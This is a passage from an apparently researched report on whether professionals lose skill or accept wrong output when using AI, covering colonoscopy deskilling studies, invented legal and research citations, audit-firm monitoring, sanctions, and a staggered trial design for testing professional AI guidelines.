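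In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The initial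 detection rate was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker rather than lost their skill, so "deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose an ability they have used for decades, and a habit of waiting could disappear as quickly as it formed. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when such a system was on, and Fortune reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, suspects over-reliance was part of the cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous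 growths.

Later evidence points the other way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about doctors who use these systems. It is therefore still unclear whether routine AI use weakens unaided performance in colonoscopy, and there is even less evidence for lawyers, surveyors and accountants.

### Requiring unaided practice

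Requiring members to do some of their work without AI may not be enough. After the system arrived, the Polish doctors still carried out 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the study (47%) without it, and this didn't prevent the drop. Few professional bodies would be willing to require that much unaided work.

Unaided practice can also harm the client. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If those figures hold, doctors who leave the AI off just to stay in practice will miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the benefit, because doctors used to AI may do worse than usual in the group without it. Even so, a guideline shouldn't put patients at risk to keep their doctors in practice.

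Practice on finished work avoids this problem. A doctor can review recorded examinations, and a surveyor can read an old lease and compare their notes with what the firm eventually established. People also find out what they missed, which often doesn't happen in ordinary unaided work. An hour every three months would be a reasonable starting point, but no experiment has established how much is enough. Professional bodies could require more practice for skills that members need urgently when a system fails, and less for those they can look up.

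### A clause that an auditor can check

"Members should avoid over-reliance on AI" tells a member nothing about what to do on Monday morning, and no auditor could say whether the member had done it. The following version requires actions that leave a trace:

> When a question of professional judgement could materially affect the client, the member must record a provisional answer before seeing the AI system's answer, and must keep the provisional answer out of the prompt. If the member's final answer differs from the provisional one, the member must record the fact or source that justified the change. The AI system's own explanation is not enough. A member who rejects the AI system's answer must briefly record why. At least once a year, each firm must test its members on examples from their field that include both right and wrong AI output. It must record how often they accept wrong output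 and reject right output, and change its training or procedures in response.

The first duty covers only judgements because it takes time. Physicians in Everett's trial took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, so a doctor who did this for sixty routine messages a day would lose about an hour. Summaries and extracted figures fall under the ordinary duty to check them against the originals. A medical body should also add an exception for emergencies.

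| Requirement | What the auditor compares | How a member could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | The time of the note and the time of the AI's answer | Write something vague, or look at the AI's answer on a phone first |
| View kept out of the prompt | The note and the saved prompt | Use a tool that keeps no record |
| Reason for a change | The final answer and the source named | Name a source without reading it |
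| Yearly test | This year's two rates and last year's | Use errors that are too easy to spot |

Auditors can catch some evasion by reviewing many files together. If a member's provisional answers match the AI's in all fifty files reviewed, including several where the AI was wrong, the member probably saw the AI's answers first. For a sole practitioner, the professional body would have to supply the yearly test, since people can't plant errors for themselves to find.

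## Whether the guidelines change what professionals do

Nobody has yet shown that an AI guideline makes professionals accept fewer wrong outputs. The closest studies measured other things, such as what people said they would do, how much they used AI, or how many errors judges wrote about. Most results are discouraging, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

To prove that a guideline works, researchers would have to show that professionals accept a smaller share of wrong AI output and that the guideline is the reason. Suppose a surveyors' body issues a rule in January, and by December its members send clients half as many wrong AI-written lease summaries. If the main software supplier released a better model in June, the surveyors may be checking as carelessly as before but have fewer errors to miss. Researchers therefore need to know what share of the wrong summaries surveyors accepted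 before and after the rule, and how that share changed over the same months among surveyors without the rule.

### Experiments on codes of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is the best-designed study of professional codes, though it is not about AI. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers read 11 short stories about dilemmas at work. In one, a developer could either download company data to a personal drive and work at home or stay late at the office.

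The researchers randomly chose 78 participants to read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The other 90 read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any story, among either students or professionals.

This result is limited evidence because, with about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 27 percentage points on a single story. In a story about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 50% of the others, but this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for making 11 comparisons. Participants also reported what they would do, not what they had done. The comparison group had read a general reminder about ethics, so the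 experiment tested only whether the code had any effect beyond that reminder.

Other research on codes is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two in which the code made no significant difference.

A professional who accepts wrong AI output usually hasn't noticed the error, whereas a developer who takes data home knows there is a choice to make. The ACM experiment is therefore better evidence about whether general statements of responsibility change behaviour than about whether specific duties to check do.

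Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used software to cheat emissions tests, and none of them said they would write software to evade a test. Students who didn't mention it were more willing to. Those who remember such news may simply be more careful people, but the finding may still be useful to drafters, because real cases take little effort to add to a guideline. The UK tax bodies already do something similar with their worked examples.

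### Journals with and without AI policies

The largest comparison of settings with and without AI rules covers academic journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies allowed AI use but required authors to disclose it. The share of AI-written text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

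This does not show that the policies failed, because most of them were not meant to stop people using AI. He and Bu estimated AI use from word patterns across large groups of papers, so they could not distinguish harmless polishing from text an author had copied without reading. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers.

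The figures on disclosure give more reason to doubt that the policies work. A search of 75,172 full-text papers published since 2023 found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. About 70% of all the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference. The search covered only the methods and acknowledgements, so it missed authors who disclosed in a cover letter. Even so, in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

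Most of these authors faced little risk of anyone noticing. ICML, a major machine learning conference, did check its peer reviewers for violations. According to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken AI rules they had explicitly agreed to follow. The agreement may have deterred other reviewers, but we can't tell how many from the number of violations alone.

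### What the court database counts

The most quoted figures about professionals and AI errors come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists court decisions worldwide in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth.

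Much of the 19% fall between the first and third quarters may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held 719 cases when Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) examined it in mid-December 2025. The count for those earlier years has since grown by nearly a third, and decisions from the last two weeks of December can explain only a little of that growth.

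Older cases were also added to the database in 2026. The copy from 8 May contains 1,398 cases, including dozens from April and May, but by November the database held 1,406 cases dated before April. If late additions eventually raise the third-quarter figure by 23% and leave the first-quarter figure unchanged, the decline between the two quarters will disappear. Some first-quarter cases will probably be added too, but there have already been six more months to add them.

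The dates are also misleading because Charlotin tracks decisions and appears to list each case by the date of the ruling, which can come long after the filing. In November 2026, for example, Law360 reported sanctions for a brief that lawyers had filed the year before. A guideline issued this summer could have improved filings immediately but had little effect on this autumn's count.

The number of Canadian decisions with fictitious citations was still rising in spring 2026. *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), an opinion piece in National Magazine, counts 7 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April, a rate that would bring the 2026 total to about 180. The article says that none of the legal system's responses has slowed the rise. But nobody knows how fast the number would have risen without them, and the count ends too early to show any decline in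 the second half of the year.

### Why the numbers rose and may now be falling

More lawyers use AI, which would raise the number of bad filings even if each lawyer became more careful. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at American firms over the summer) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of bad filings fell while use grew, the error rate per use must have fallen even faster.

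Better detection can raise or lower the number of fake-citation cases in the database. The number rises when opposing lawyers start searching for every citation, and falls when lawyers run the same searches before they file. It can also fall without any change in lawyers' behaviour if judges get tired of explaining the problem and mention fake citations only in passing, because those cases do not qualify for the database.

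Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), he argues that the figures from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools are badly out of date. That is plausible for the tools firms pay for, but it was less clearly true of free ones when Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The newer models did not improve steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. These results are a reason to doubt that tools improved smoothly before 2026, but not to doubt that they have improved now, because far stronger models have appeared since.

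Citation-checking software could also reduce the number of cases in Charlotin's database faster than it reduces the harm. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5 search legal databases, it caught every nonexistent citation in their test but only 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real case. Such misrepresentations are also less likely to appear in Charlotin's database.

Guidelines and professional discipline apply to lawyers but not to people who represent themselves, so the two groups can be roughly compared. These American figures come from *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), which took them from the database on 27 July.

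| US decisions | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| By people representing themselves | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| By lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Lawyers' share of the cases fell by one or two points, less than would be expected if guidelines had made them much more careful. The number of cases rose at nearly the same rate in both groups, which suggests that the increase had little to do with professional rules.

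The comparison can't rule out a benefit, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than other people's, and their share might have risen without guidelines. Lawyers may also have responded to the American Bar Association's opinion in 2024, before these figures begin. But the falling totals alone don't show that guidelines work, since lawyers have done barely better than people no guideline covers.

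### Invented references in research papers

Research papers are better than court decisions for measuring how many errors get through, because researchers can check every reference instead of relying on judges to report errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review, and one archive of published articles.

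The researchers searched large databases for the title of each reference and counted those they could not find. Some titles had always been missing because of typing mistakes or obscure sources, so they used the rate from before AI chatbots became common as a baseline and treated only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in the published articles and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for social science and law. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025, and they found no sign that the growth was slowing.

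The errors were spread thinly over many papers, so they can't be blamed on a few reckless authors. Most of the affected papers contained mainly real references. It looks as if people accepted a list from an AI system and checked only some of it, or none.

Reviewers and editors removed few of the errors, which matters for professional bodies that rely on a second reader. About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, the largest of the three preprint sites, got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to publication and found that 85% of those references remained in the published versions.

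The size of the problem is uncertain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate for published articles in the larger audit works out at about one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identifier, which an invented reference may lack, and this probably explains part of the gap. Both teams still found a steep rise during a period when most leading journals adopted AI policies.

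That timing doesn't show that the policies were useless, since errors might have risen faster without them. Researchers could find out fairly easily by combining the two sets of data. If they had the date each journal adopted its policy, they could compare invented references in early and late adopters. They could also separate policies that require only disclosure from those that require authors to check their references. This would be the nearest thing to a direct test of whether guidelines reduce the errors that real professionals let through.

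### Audit firms that did not measure

Audit firms are well placed to find out whether their AI rules work, because they already inspect samples of finished audits. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator, reviewed how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools, including AI. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) names them as Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars. All had built such tools into their audits, but none formally measured the effect on audit quality. Some also lacked performance indicators for the tools, according to caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025).

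The FRC's finding means that the firms could not have known whether the tools made audits better or worse. They approved a tool before use but then had no figures to show whether audit teams caught more or fewer misstatements with it. The firms may have started measuring since then, and a regulator could find out by asking each firm how many errors in AI-assisted audits its auditors had reviewed and passed before inspectors found them.

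### What sanctions add to guidance

The High Court of England and Wales reviewed the guidance that regulators and professional bodies had published on AI and concluded in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025 that guidance on its own was insufficient. The court was hearing two cases together in which lawyers had cited invented authorities. In one of them, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. The judges told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managers of law firms to take practical steps to make sure that lawyers followed the guidance, and warned that courts would ask about those steps in future cases.

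Judges can't easily estimate how often guidance works, because they see only the lawyers it failed to help. They don't hear about the barrister who reads the guidance, checks a citation and deletes it. But the High Court could still see that nobody was making sure lawyers followed the advice. *Leiske v. Kidd* later showed that even a firm with a policy and a training programme can have the same problem.

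Mistakes have continued since *Ayinde*. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report from November 2026 that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. Someone who types a question into a search engine may not think of it as using AI, and so may not think to apply a rule that covers only "AI use". This is another reason to require a check of every source, wherever it came from.

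Sanctions vary widely. Many courts only issue a warning, and most of the American fines that Langham counted for 2025 were modest. Ten were under $100, 37 were between $1,000 and $5,000, and four were above $50,000. Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Charlotin's database. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court recommending that the Alabama State Bar find a lawyer incompetent to practise. In Australia, a lawyer lost the right to practise as a principal.

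It is unclear whether any of this deters people. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then did. His case doesn't show how common this is, because lawyers who kept the same promise did not make the news.

In Langham's figures, the share of American cases with a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in the first seven months of 2026, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. Both shares will probably rise, because many of the 2026 cases were still open. Langham sees a crackdown, but her figures so far give lawyers no particular reason to expect harsher treatment than in 2025.

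The chance of getting caught may matter more than the size of the fine. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a March 2026 paper in which researchers found that service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This finding strengthens the case for random file audits. Nobody has tested them on AI work either, but they would at least produce data on members who never come before a judge.

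### How to test a guideline fairly

A professional body can test its guideline by introducing it at different times in different firms and planting errors in the work that members review. It would randomly divide volunteer firms into three groups and give every firm the same kind of test every six months.

| Test | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guideline starts | Without it | Without it | Without it |
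| After 6 months | Under it | Without it | Without it |
| After 12 months | Under it | Under it | Without it |
| After 18 months | Under it | Under it | Under it |

The most useful comparisons are at 6 and 12 months, when some firms have the guideline and others don't. A new AI model or a well-publicised scandal in the fifth month would affect all three groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. Firms in group C keep their existing duties while they wait. If the rule is already in force everywhere, the body can still randomise who gets extra help or random file audits, which would show whether those additions work.

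Each test would mix correct AI outputs with others containing planted errors that a reasonable check would expose. Lawyers could use Liu and colleagues' collection of 1,300 excerpts from briefs, which contain planted errors of five kinds, from invented cases to misused real ones. The test files should look like ordinary work and arrive in the ordinary queue, because people are more careful when they know they are being tested. Someone outside the review team must make sure that no test file reaches a client.

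The body also has to decide how large an improvement it wants to be able to detect. Suppose members without the guideline accept 35% of the planted errors, about the rate at which the dermatologists gave up right answers for wrong ones, and the body hopes to bring this down to 25%. The number of decisions needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75)]² ÷ (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 329

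The 0.30 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference that is only due to chance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Only decisions about wrong outputs count towards the 329.

One person's decisions tend to be similar, because some reviewers are consistently more careful than others. Ten decisions by one surveyor therefore provide less information than one decision each by ten surveyors. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the body must multiply the 329 by 1 + (errors per person − 1) × 0.1.

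| Planted errors per person | Decisions needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | 329 |
| 5 | 461 | 93 |
| 10 | 625 | 63 |
| 20 | 954 | 48 |

Ten errors each is a reasonable compromise. With twenty, the body would need only 15 fewer people per group, but everyone's workload would double. Most reviewers would lose concentration, and many would guess what was going on.

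Colleagues also make similar decisions, because they share software, deadlines and a boss. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.02, a body that tests ten people per firm on ten errors each needs about 1,220 decisions, or 13 firms, in each group. Both correlations are guesses until someone runs a pilot. These sample sizes are for a single comparison between two groups of equal size. A statistician would have to adjust them for the staggered schedule, where repeated tests of the same firms add information.

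Each round of review takes a modest amount of time. If 260 people in 26 firms each review 20 files at ten minutes a file, each person spends a little over three hours, for a total of under 900 hours.

The test must also record how often members reject output that is right. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who knew that a researcher would review their use of AI relied on it less and gave fewer correct answers, although their pay depended only on accuracy. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) similarly reports that workers followed AI recommendations about 14% less when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on them. File audits and disclosure rules could have the same side effect.

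Before the first test, the professional body should publish what it will measure and how large a fall would count as success, and let an outside researcher run the analysis. Otherwise it will be tempted to report whichever result looks best. It should also decide in advance what to do if the guideline makes no difference. For a rule with as much paperwork as the RICS standard, it would be sensible to drop the requirements that take members the most time and test a different version in the next group of firms.
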